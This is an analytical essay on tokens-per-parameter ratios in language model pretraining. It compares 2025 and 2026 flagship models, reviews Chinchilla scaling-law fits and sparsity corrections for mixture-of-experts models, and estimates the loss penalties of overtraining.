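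DeepSeek's newest model activates 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing an answer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that the network has an encoder and a decoder of 20 layers each, and that most of a user's prompt can skip the full decoder. For pretraining, 16 billion is the better divisor because next-token prediction needs the decoder. Using 8 billion would double tokens per active parameter to 5,600. The total in the table combines 552 billion parameters in the main network with 196 billion in a lookup memory called Engram. Without Engram, tokens per total parameter would be 82.

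The published active parameter count for K2-Horizon-375B excludes embeddings. Including both embedding matrices would lower its ratio from 640 to about 570 tokens per parameter, and also including 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training would raise it back to about 640.

Tokenizers also differ. For example, *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens "measured with the Motif tokenizer". These differences are too small to explain the gaps between the models and the trend line.

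The table is incomplete. It still needs entries for GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which the K2-Horizon team chose to compare with its flagship. The comparison excludes Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, at 865 tokens per active parameter, because Microsoft has not released its weights, and Mistral Large 4, at an imputed 820, because its token count is an estimate. Both would fall below the line.

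### Growth since 2025

Of the eight 2026 models with a count of their own, which excludes the continued Kimi K2.5, six are below the trend line and only DeepSeek's two Flash models are above it. On average, the eight have about 64% of the ratio that the line predicts. (Averages of ratios in this part are geometric means, which suit quantities that grow by multiplication.)

That shortfall alone doesn't refute growth of 3.05 times a year. By mid-2026 the line extends nearly a year past its last data point, and the uncertainty in its slope makes its value there uncertain by about a factor of three. A steady trend with a slightly lower slope would also fit. Refitting the line to all 49 models from Chinchilla to K2-Horizon, including the 2025 flagships missing from the original table, gives growth of 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 2.3 to 3.6.

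However, a line fitted to almost five years of data responds slowly to a recent change. A more direct test is to compare the 2025 flagships with the 2026 flagships, where a flagship is the largest model in its family with a published token count. The 2025 group has ten models.

| 2025 flagship | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
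| MiniMax-01 | 45.9 billion | 12 trillion | 261 | 26 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 188 | 188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 519 | 519 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 1,294 | 55 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 1,636 | 153 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 15 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 438 | 438 |
| GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 719 | 65 |
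| OLMo 3 32B | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 188 | 188 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,308 | 43 |

Their average is 537 tokens per active parameter. The six flagships of 2026 (GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, LongCat-2.0, Inkling, A.X K2 and K2-Horizon-375B) average 627. The groups are about 13 months apart, so the ratio grew by a factor of only about 1.15 a year. The 95% interval for that factor is 0.6 to 2.2, so the ratio could have fallen substantially, but even the upper end is well below 3.1.

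A.X K2 has by far the lowest ratio in the group, and leaving it out raises growth to 1.4 times a year. Counting DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as a flagship also gives 1.4. It arguably qualifies, since DeepSeek reports that the model's base version is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding.

Leaving OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b out of the 2025 group probably has the opposite effect. This open-weight model, released that August, activates only 5.1 billion parameters per token, and OpenAI says training took 2.1 million Nvidia H100 hours. At 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak, that would be enough for roughly 100 trillion tokens, or 19,000 per active parameter. The true ratio could be much lower, because such a sparse model uses its chips inefficiently and some of the hours may have gone to reinforcement learning. Any ratio near 19,000 would raise the 2025 average and make the slowdown sharper.

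The two largest models of 2026 are probably below the trend line too. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 104 billion active parameters for Moonshot's model, 3.25 times as many as Kimi K2 had a year earlier. Moonshot would have needed about 50 trillion tokens to match Kimi K2's ratio of 484, which is more than any count in the 2026 table, and nearly 150 trillion to stay on the trend line. Qwen3.8, whose model card lists 95 billion active parameters but no token count, would also have needed more tokens than any count in the table to reach either ratio. If both models were trained on 45 trillion tokens, the highest count in the table, their ratios would be about 430 for Kimi K3 and 470 for Qwen3.8.

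Growth in flagship ratios has therefore very probably slowed since mid-2025. It is harder to tell by how much, because the sample is only six models from six developers, and a different mix of developers could move the average by a third. For a forecast that starts from the 2026 record, a growth factor of 1.0 to 1.5 per year is a more reasonable central range than 3.1. In November 2026 the old trend gives about 2,100 tokens per active parameter, 3.3 times the flagship average. At a fixed amount of compute, a forecaster using the old trend would overestimate training tokens by a factor of 1.8 and underestimate active parameters by the same factor.

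### Growth in tokens and growth in model size

The ratio's growth factor is the growth factor of tokens divided by that of active parameters. In separate fits to Epoch AI's table, tokens grew by a factor of 3.8 a year and active parameters by a factor of 1.25. Meta's 70-billion-parameter models are the clearest example of training data growing faster than model size. Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and Llama 3-70B, released nine months later, was trained on 15 trillion.

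| Yearly growth | Tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 to July 2025, 33 models | 3.8 | 1.25 | 3.05 |
| Flagships of 2025 to flagships of 2026 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.15 |

The slowdown comes mainly from slower growth in training tokens. Average training data for flagships rose from 14.5 trillion tokens in 2025 to 24 trillion in 2026, while average active parameters rose from 27 billion to 38 billion. The largest published token count rose even less, from the roughly 40 trillion Meta reported for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025 to 45 trillion in the 2026 table.

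Comparing successive models from the same developer gives similar results, and changes in which developers are in the sample don't affect the comparison. Between DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro, tokens grew by a factor of 2.2 and active parameters by a factor of 1.3, so the ratio rose by a factor of 1.7 in a year and a half. Zhipu AI increased both by about a quarter between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, which left the ratio almost unchanged. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* says that SK Telecom added experts for A.X K2 but kept active parameters at the previous model's 33 billion.

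The leading closed models may instead have become smaller. Erdil argued in December 2024 that frontier models had shrunk to about a tenth the size of GPT-4, which he put at 1.8 trillion parameters. He inferred this from serving speeds and prices. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, whereas GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Using a model of inference costs on Nvidia's H200 chips, he estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two. He guessed 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o.

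If those estimates are right and the training data didn't shrink too, the reduction in model size alone raised tokens per total parameter in closed frontier models about tenfold in under two years. But the estimates are based on prices and speeds, and a company can change either without changing the size of its model. They also cover only total parameters, so they don't show how many parameters each token used.

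Erdil did not expect the shrinking to last. He attributed it to rising demand from users, the move to the Chinchilla scaling laws, inference-time reasoning, and training on the output of larger models. He thought at least the first two were largely one-time changes, and he gave about 80% odds that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Open-weight models, at least, have since grown well past that size. DeepSeek-V3, released the month he wrote, has 671 billion total parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

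### The same record divided by total parameters

In the original 33 models, tokens per total parameter still rose clearly, by a factor of 2.3 a year. In the 49 models up to November 2026, dividing by total parameters lowers the annual growth factor from 2.8 to 1.3, and the interval of 0.98 to 1.7 includes 1, which would mean no growth.

The reason is the change from dense models to mixtures of experts. Dense models make up 27 of the original 33, but every large model in the 2026 table is a mixture of experts. Looking only at mixtures of experts, and leaving out Grok-1 because its token count is a guess, gives these averages:

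| Year | Models | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter | Total parameters divided by active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 | 260 | 33 | 8 |
| 2025 | 6 | 790 | 46 | 17 |
| 2026 | 8 | 900 | 36 | 25 |

Tokens per active parameter more than tripled in two years, while tokens per total parameter rose and then fell back. Developers roughly tripled the number of total parameters for each active one over the same period, which accounts for nearly all of the rise in tokens per active parameter. Kimi K3 continues this trend, with 16 of its 896 experts active for each token, compared with 8 of 384 in Kimi K2.

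LongCat-2.0 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, and DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were also trained on about 20. Across these four models, the total ratio shows no trend from December 2024 to mid-2026, while the ratio of tokens to active parameters rises from 400 to about 700. But 20 is not a general rule for mixtures of experts, whose total ratios in the two tables of flagships and 2026 models range from 12 for A.X K2 to 153 for Qwen3-235B-A22B.

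## Working out which ratio is compute-optimal

Whether Kimi K2's 484 tokens per active parameter is high depends on the compute-optimal ratio, the one that would have given the lowest loss for the same compute. Most estimates of that ratio for dense models lie between 10 and 40. The ratio is higher for mixture-of-experts models when counted per active parameter, probably by a factor of two to six, but the evidence comes from models far smaller than Kimi K2.

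### The loss formula and its lowest point

The third method of Hoffmann and colleagues fits a single formula to the final loss of every training run:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. The other five values come from the fit. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly each extra loss shrinks as N and D grow.

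*Chinchilla Scaling*, the replication by Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI, gives E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these values, limited model size adds 0.081 to Chinchilla's loss and limited data adds 0.075, for a total loss of 1.97. Gopher used about the same compute on a model four times larger, so limited size adds only 0.050 to its loss but limited data adds 0.132, for a total of 2.00.

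To find the best split, substitute D = C/6N into the formula, so that the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

At the lowest point the derivative with respect to N is zero, which simplifies to

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is the reduction in loss from a small proportional increase in parameters, and the right side is the increase in loss from the equal proportional cut in tokens that keeps compute fixed. For Chinchilla the two sides are 0.028 and 0.027, so it was very close to the optimum. For Gopher they are 0.017 and 0.048, so its developers should have used fewer parameters and more tokens for the same compute.

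Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Dividing the second by the first gives the compute-optimal ratio:

D/N = (1/G²)(C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

Compute drops out of this expression only if α = β. If α is larger, the extra loss from limited model size shrinks faster than the extra loss from limited data, so a growing share of new compute should go to tokens, and the ratio rises as compute grows. If β is larger, the ratio falls.

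*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refits the formula to the DeepMind team's runs on C4, a collection of web text, with α and β required to be equal. Both exponents come out at 0.353. The ratio then simplifies to (B/A)^(1/α), which is 19.6 tokens per parameter at every level of compute.

### Estimates for dense models

The formula published in the 2022 Chinchilla paper does not agree with the paper's rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The coefficients as printed give 93 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute. The unrounded coefficients, which Besiroglu and his colleagues found in the paper's source file, give 59. Most of the difference between 93 and 59 comes from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28.

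The Epoch AI team recovered 245 runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. They left out five outliers with very few tokens per parameter and refitted the formula. The new fit gives 18 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute, in line with the DeepMind team's first two methods. One of the DeepMind authors confirmed that the original fit was wrong because the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The early stop also explains why the original paper gave such a narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent describing how model size grows with compute. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 runs.

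Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another problem in the original paper, which lists parameter counts for its 50 models that don't match those a standard formula gives for their layers and widths. The gap averages 7.4% and reaches 15.2%. The researchers repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

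Meta's estimate is about twice as high. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta chose a size for its largest model. Its researchers used the DeepMind team's second method, fitting a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters and budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. The best number of tokens grew as C^0.53. Extended to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the trend suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 per parameter. (Some forecasters use 37, which is what a rounded 15 trillion tokens gives for the 405-billion-parameter model that Meta actually trained.)

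If tokens grow as C^0.53, parameters grow as C^0.47 and the ratio grows as C^0.06. The ratio then rises 15% for every tenfold increase in compute, or about 50% for a thousandfold increase. Working backwards from 41 gives an optimum of about 25 at Meta's largest experimental budget and 16 at its smallest. Meta's experiments therefore agree fairly well with the figure of 20, and much of the gap between 20 and 41 comes from extrapolating a slight upward trend over a 3,800-fold increase in compute.

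Meta's stated sizes are safer to use than sizes recalculated from its printed formula, D = 0.29 × C^0.53, which gives only 10.5 trillion tokens and a ratio of 17. Rounding explains part of the discrepancy, but even the largest values that round to 0.29 and 0.53 give only 14.3 trillion tokens.

| Estimate | Training data | Optimal tokens per parameter | Change with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest-loss runs | MassiveText | 20 to 22 | Almost none |
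| *Chinchilla Scaling* | Same runs, refitted | 23 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 18 at Chinchilla's compute | Falls 6% per tenfold increase |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Same runs, three parameter counts | About 20 | Falls by 0.6 to 1.2 per tenfold increase |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | C4 | 19.6 | None, by assumption |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Meta's own mix | 41 at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Rises 15% per tenfold increase |
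| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC | 10 to 12 | No clear trend |

### Why the estimates differ

Data quality is the usual explanation. Besiroglu and his colleagues cite a finding by the developer DeepSeek that cleaner data lowers the best ratio, presumably because the model learns more from each token. The estimate of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter seems to fit, since it comes from two pools of filtered web text. However, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* also compared several ways of selecting documents from those pools, and they all gave similar ratios. If quality mattered greatly across the range those methods produced, the ratios should have differed more.

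Tokenizers don't explain Meta's high figure. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that packing more text into each token lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. Llama 3's tokenizer fits 3.94 characters of English into each token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's, so it should have lowered Meta's estimate.

The way researchers count parameters can affect whether the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters rises, falls or stays flat as compute grows. Schaeffer and colleagues distorted the counts and refitted the formula each time. Multiplying every count by the same number shifted the optimal ratio but left it equally flat. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model made the ratio rise with compute, and subtracting a fixed number made it fall. Including or leaving out embeddings has a similar effect. The largest distortions, of about 40 million parameters either way, moved α from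 0.20 to 0.48. This was an extreme test, since the smallest model had only 42 million parameters.

The parabola method can also misplace the optimum. If α and β differ, the loss rises more steeply on one side of the optimum than on the other, so the lowest point of a symmetrical fitted curve is slightly off. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines this bias and another that arises when the tested model sizes are not centred on the optimum. The second bias can change as compute grows, so it may produce a slope like Meta's even if the true ratio is constant.

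The compute-optimal ratio also depends on architecture. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares ordinary Transformers with xLSTM, a design whose compute grows only linearly with the length of the text. The Transformers had the higher optimal ratio, and in both designs the ratio fell as models grew.

The data behind the rule of 20 are too imprecise to show whether the ratio rises or falls as compute grows. The Epoch AI refit estimates the exponent for model size at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, so the 95% interval for the change in the ratio runs from a 20% fall to an 11% rise per tenfold increase in compute. The upper end is close to Meta's estimate of a 15% rise. For a dense model at the largest compute budgets, I would use 15 to 45 tokens per parameter, and extend the range down to 10 for heavily filtered data.

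### How flat the loss is near the optimum

The more fundamental reason for the disagreement is that the loss changes very little near its minimum. By the Epoch AI refit, training with Chinchilla's compute at half or double the best ratio would raise the loss by only 0.06%, equivalent to losing about 4% of the compute.

In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) at the chip company Cerebras tested the compute-optimal ratio on the Pile, a public collection of text. Loss was lowest at 20 to 30 tokens per parameter and nearly flat up to 40, while repeated runs differed by about 0.35% from chance alone. They also trained seven models, of 111 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 tokens per parameter and fitted a curve to the losses. The Pythia models provide a comparison because their developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens of the Pile.

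| Model | Tokens per parameter | Loss above the Cerebras-GPT curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 25 | 0.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 43 | 0.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 107 | 1.8% |

The first two gaps are about as large as the random variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that a ratio of 20 is better than 25 or 43. The third gap is clearly larger, but some of it could come from other differences in how the two teams trained their models.

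Loss also becomes less sensitive to the ratio of tokens to parameters as compute grows. At Chinchilla's compute, a developer would have to miss the best ratio by a factor of about five to raise the loss by 0.35%. Meta saw its curves flatten as budgets grew and concluded that small changes in the split between parameters and tokens would hardly matter, so it settled on 405 billion parameters without locating the optimum precisely. This flatness also gives developers room to choose a smaller model when they expect high serving costs.

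Because the loss curve is flat near the optimum, a developer could have chosen any of a wide range of ratios without noticeably harming the model. For a forecaster, the optimum is therefore weak evidence of the ratio a developer actually used.

### Why a mixture of experts has a higher optimum

The balance between the two kinds of extra loss also explains why the compute-optimal number of tokens per active parameter is higher for a mixture of experts than for a dense model. Suppose a developer adds experts to a dense model but keeps the number of active parameters the same. Each token takes as much compute as before, but the model can store more, so the extra loss from limited size falls. The extra loss from limited data stays the same and is now too large by comparison. The developer can restore the balance by making the active part smaller and using the saved compute to train on more tokens.

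Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) measured this effect at Apple in *Parameters vs FLOPs*. They trained models in which between 0% and 98% of the experts were idle for each token, with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. At every budget, greater sparsity raised the best number of total parameters, lowered the best number of active ones and reduced the loss. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same three effects in new runs at five budgets, so their direction is well supported.

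The size of the effect is less certain. Forecasters have read from one of the Apple team's charts that the optimal ratio rises about 3 times at 87% sparsity and 6 times at 97%. The paper's text gives neither multiple, but its fitted formula allows a check:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ N^γ) + e

Here N is total parameters and S is the share of experts that are idle. The third term depends on sparsity alone, and the fourth lets the effect of sparsity vary with model size. If active parameters are roughly (1−S)N, the training compute is 6(1−S)ND, and the lowest loss for a given budget falls at these ratios:

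| Training compute | Dense | 87.5% sparsity | 97% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 41 | 99 (2.4 times) | 135 (3.3 times) |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 28 | 49 (1.8 times) | 58 (2.1 times) |

These multiples are well below 3 and 6, but the formula is unreliable. It explains only 68% of the variation in the team's held-out runs. Its multiples shrink as compute grows, even though the paper reports that the optimal number of active parameters falls faster with sparsity at larger budgets. When extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, it gives a dense optimum of about 4 tokens per parameter, far below every estimate in the table of dense models. The chart follows the measurements more closely because the team fitted a separate parabola for each budget and level of sparsity. The multiple of 6 could therefore be right, but it is the top of a plausible range that starts near 2.

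The calculation also treats all of a model's parameters as belonging to experts, which somewhat understates the active share of a real model.

### Correcting the comparison for Kimi K2

Kimi K2 was trained on 484 tokens per active parameter, about 2.2 times the optimum after allowing for scale and sparsity. That optimum is about 220 tokens per active parameter, which comes from taking 37 for a large dense model and multiplying by 6 for sparsity. Kimi K2 looks extremely overtrained by the Chinchilla rule, because 484 is 24 times that rule's 20 tokens per parameter.

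This correction assumes that Meta's estimate applies to Moonshot's data and tokenizer, and that the multiple of 6 holds at Kimi K2's compute, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is some 3,000 times the largest budget in the Apple experiments. Kimi K2 is also slightly sparser than the 97% case, with 97.9% of its experts idle for each token.

Kimi K2 used about a thirteenth of Llama 3.1-405B's compute, so if the optimal ratio rises with compute as C^0.06, the dense starting point should be about 32 tokens per parameter instead of 37. The table shows how much each choice matters.

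| Dense optimum | Multiple for sparsity | Optimum per active parameter | Kimi K2's 484 relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 20 | 24 times |
| 37 | 6 | 222 | 2.2 times |
| 32, adjusted for compute | 6 | 191 | 2.5 times |
| 32, adjusted for compute | 3.3 | 105 | 4.6 times |
| 20 | 6 | 120 | 4.0 times |
| 20 | 3.3 | 66 | 7.3 times |
| 11 | 3.3 | 36 | 13 times |

The answer of about 2 therefore comes from using the highest plausible value for each input. A range of 2 to 7 is easier to defend, and a team that believed its data was as clean as the filtered web pools might put the figure above 10. But 24 is almost certainly too high, because it is based on the assumption that sparsity has no effect.

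The same correction reduces the apparent rise in overtraining since 2024. Developers have made their models sparser over that period, so the compute-optimal number of tokens per active parameter has probably risen along with the ratios they chose.

### Tokens per total parameter and reasoning

All these optima minimise pretraining loss, but a model with a lower loss is not always better at the tasks its developer cares about. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many small mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens. They varied the models' width, the number of experts per layer (from 8 to 256) and the number of experts that process each token (from 2 to 16).

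As the team added experts, pretraining loss kept falling and scores kept improving on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first and then got worse. Accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter, while accuracy on memory tests was higher with fewer tokens per parameter, meaning larger models. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering removed the difference. Among models with the same pretraining loss, those with more active parameters did better on reasoning tasks.

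The ratio of 20 at which reasoning peaked matches the Chinchilla rule, but it didn't give the lowest loss in these experiments, since loss kept falling at lower ratios. Every model was trained on the same 125 billion tokens, so a ratio of 20 always meant a model with about 6 billion total parameters. The experiments therefore can't show whether reasoning suffers because the ratio drops below 20 or because a model of this kind grows beyond 6 billion parameters. Separating the two would require repeating the experiments with several amounts of data.

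DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are close to this peak, at 22 and 21 tokens per total parameter. That is a reason to keep recording the total ratio, but it is too early to treat 20 as a target for models a hundred times larger than the ones tested.

Similarly, the Apple team found that its sparser models did worse on reading comprehension at equal pretraining loss. Both findings suggest that a developer who cares about reasoning may use fewer experts than the loss formula implies, which would lower the multiple in the sparsity correction.

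### Which fitted laws can support an extrapolation

A fitted formula can match every run in an experiment and still give the wrong optimum if the runs cover too few ratios. Suppose a team trains all its models at 20 tokens per parameter and α equals β. The formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/20^α)/N^α

and the runs determine only the sum in brackets. Using the values from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, that sum is about 1,038. Setting A = 700 and B = 972 gives the same sum, and so does A = 350 with B = 1,979. All three versions predict identical losses for every model at 20 tokens per parameter, but they put the optimum at 20, 2.5 and 136.

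Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, turned this problem into a test that a team can apply before training anything. For each ratio k in the planned experiment, calculate k^−β. The design passes if

variance of k^−β ≥ (1 + average of k^−2β)² / 100

The value of 100 is a chosen tolerance that allows the split between the effects of size and data to be about ten times as uncertain as their combined effect. With β = 0.28, an experiment at 20 and 400 tokens per parameter passes because its variance of 0.0151 is above its threshold of 0.0123. An experiment at 20 and 100 tokens per parameter fails because its variance of 0.0061 is below its threshold of 0.0128.

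The team screened 206 papers and found 24 that fitted a scaling law in both parameters and data and described their runs well enough to check. Of those, 11 passed the check and 13 failed. Three of the papers that failed used a single ratio, 100 tokens per parameter. The DeepMind experiments, which used ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed by a wide margin.

The verdicts depend partly on the team's choices. Setting β to 0.28 for every design gives 14 passes and 10 failures. Weighting the runs as the underlying proof requires would probably give 9 passes and 15 failures. Most of the failures were also narrow, and would pass if the tolerance were loosened by less than a factor of four.

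A law that fails the test can still predict well. The law that Bhagia and colleagues fitted to runs at 20 to 200 tokens per parameter failed, yet it predicted the task losses of two larger models, at 385 and 571 tokens per parameter, to within 7%. The failure matters more when a paper uses the fit to estimate the optimal ratio. Hu and colleagues, for example, recommended 192 tokens per parameter based on runs between 10 and 60. That figure deserves little weight in a collection of estimates, because it lies far outside the tested range and depends on the split that the runs determine poorly.

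Passing doesn't guarantee a correct fit either. The DeepMind experiments pass, but the refit changed β from 0.285 to 0.366 because the original fitting program had an error.

Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 models of 5 million to 77 million parameters. In 97% of comparisons, laws fitted to a broad grid of model and dataset sizes predicted held-out losses better than laws fitted only to runs with ratios between 1 and 5. On one text dataset, the narrow range of ratios implied that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.36, while the broad grid implied C^0.68. The optimal ratio would rise steeply with compute under the narrow fit and fall steeply under the broad one, even though the models and training method were the same. The advantage of broad grids is less certain for larger models. In ten public sets of runs from other teams, laws fitted to broad grids predicted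 better in only about half of the comparisons.

Covering many ratios also doesn't make a forecast reliable far beyond the tested compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the loss formula to the smaller DeepMind runs and used it to predict the losses of the larger ones. The formula described the full set of runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. A forecaster who uses a fitted law should therefore record the range of ratios and the largest compute budget among the runs used to fit it. The DeepMind runs go up to 341 tokens per parameter and less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's compute budget. Many of the large open-weight models of 2026 exceed both limits.

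## Measuring how far developers train past the optimum, and why

The degree of overtraining, ρ, is the observed ratio of tokens to parameters divided by the optimal ratio for the model's own architecture and compute. Meta trained Llama 3-8B, a dense model, on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, which is roughly 94 times the compute-optimal 20. For Kimi K2, ρ is only 2 to 7 after the correction for sparsity.

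At fixed compute, overtraining by a factor of 100 means training a model a tenth of the optimal size on ten times the data. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tracked size instead of the ratio and found that model size relative to the Chinchilla optimum is multiplied by 0.58 each year. If he compared models at equal compute, ρ grew by a factor of about 3.0 a year, close to the 3.05 fitted to Epoch AI's table. He did not correct for sparsity, so the 3.0 figure overstates the growth.

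### Adding the cost of serving users

The compute-optimal ratio ignores what happens after training. When a model reads or writes a token for a user, it performs about two operations per active parameter, a third of the cost of training on a token. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the problem. They held the pretraining loss fixed and looked for the model size N and number of training tokens D that minimise

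6ND + 2NI

where I is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime. The developer has to estimate I before training, and the method assumes that two models with the same loss attract the same use.

In the main example in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to the same loss instead would save 17% of the total compute for training and inference. The example uses the original Chinchilla coefficients, which overestimate the optimal number of tokens per parameter. The table repeats the calculation with the corrected fit from *Chinchilla Scaling* for five models with the same predicted loss.

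| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training (10²² FLOP) | Serving (10²² FLOP) | Total (10²² FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 0.26 trillion | 20 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 7 billion | 0.58 trillion | 82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 6 billion | 0.76 trillion | 127 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 5 billion | 1.12 trillion | 225 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 4 billion | 2.08 trillion | 521 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 |

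The 7-billion-parameter model costs about a fifth more to train than the 13-billion one but only about half as much to serve, so its total cost is 28% lower. The cheapest choice is near 6 billion parameters. Below 5 billion, the developer needs so much extra training text that the savings disappear.

The loss formula also gives a general rule for the cheapest model:

I/D = 3(ρ^((α+β)/2) − 1)

With the corrected exponents, (α+β)/2 is 0.357. Overtraining by a factor of 10 then minimises total compute if the model will process 3.8 tokens at inference for every training token, and overtraining by a factor of 100 does so if it will process 12.5.

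Compute is a poor measure of cost, though. A model writes its answers one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's capacity idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that training uses 50% of a chip's peak speed and generating text uses 1%. For a model that matches the quality of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and serves 2 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla design takes only 1.3% more compute than the design that minimises compute, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest design. Developers who pay for idle capacity therefore have reason to overtrain at much lower levels of use than the compute rule implies.

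To find out whether such long training still helps, the team trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters in a single pass over web text and code. The smallest went up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, or 1.5 trillion tokens, while the larger ones stopped at 1,000 tokens per parameter or below. Loss and the error rate on a broad set of tests kept falling throughout. But the conventional loss formula overestimated the benefit of further data when the team fitted it only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, and no version of the fit described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well.

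These runs don't settle how small a useful model can be. By the corrected formula, no amount of text would bring a model with fewer than about 1.9 billion parameters to the loss in the table, because its small size alone would add too much to the loss. That limit is 15% of the size of the 13-billion-parameter model, while an earlier estimate by Harm de Vries put it nearer 30%. Sardana and colleagues saw no plateau in the loss and so found no support for a critical size, but a loss can keep falling towards a floor above the target.

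### The loss penalty at 10 and 100 times the optimum

Loss fell as training continued in the 10,000-token runs, but a larger model with the same compute would have reached a lower loss. Ruiloba Portilla therefore overstates the result in describing these runs as shrinking models "without an impact on loss". The next table estimates the loss penalty at Chinchilla's compute, again using the fit from *Chinchilla Scaling*. The last column shows the compute that an optimally split run would need to reach the same loss.

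| Degree of overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss above the minimum | Compute needed at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 180 | 23 billion | 4.2 trillion | 0.013 | 63% |
| 100 | 1,800 | 7.2 billion | 13 trillion | 0.055 | 18% |

Overtraining by a factor of 10 wastes about a third of the training compute but makes the model less than a third of the optimal size, which is worthwhile for a developer with many users. Overtraining by a factor of 100 wastes more than four fifths of the training compute and makes the model a tenth of the optimal size.

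The fit's standard errors make these penalties moderately uncertain. If both exponents move by two standard errors in the same direction and the reducible loss is held fixed, the penalty ranges from 0.010 to 0.017 at a factor of 10 and from 0.043 to 0.069 at a factor of 100. These ranges are only illustrative, because errors in the exponents are linked to errors in the formula's constant, E.

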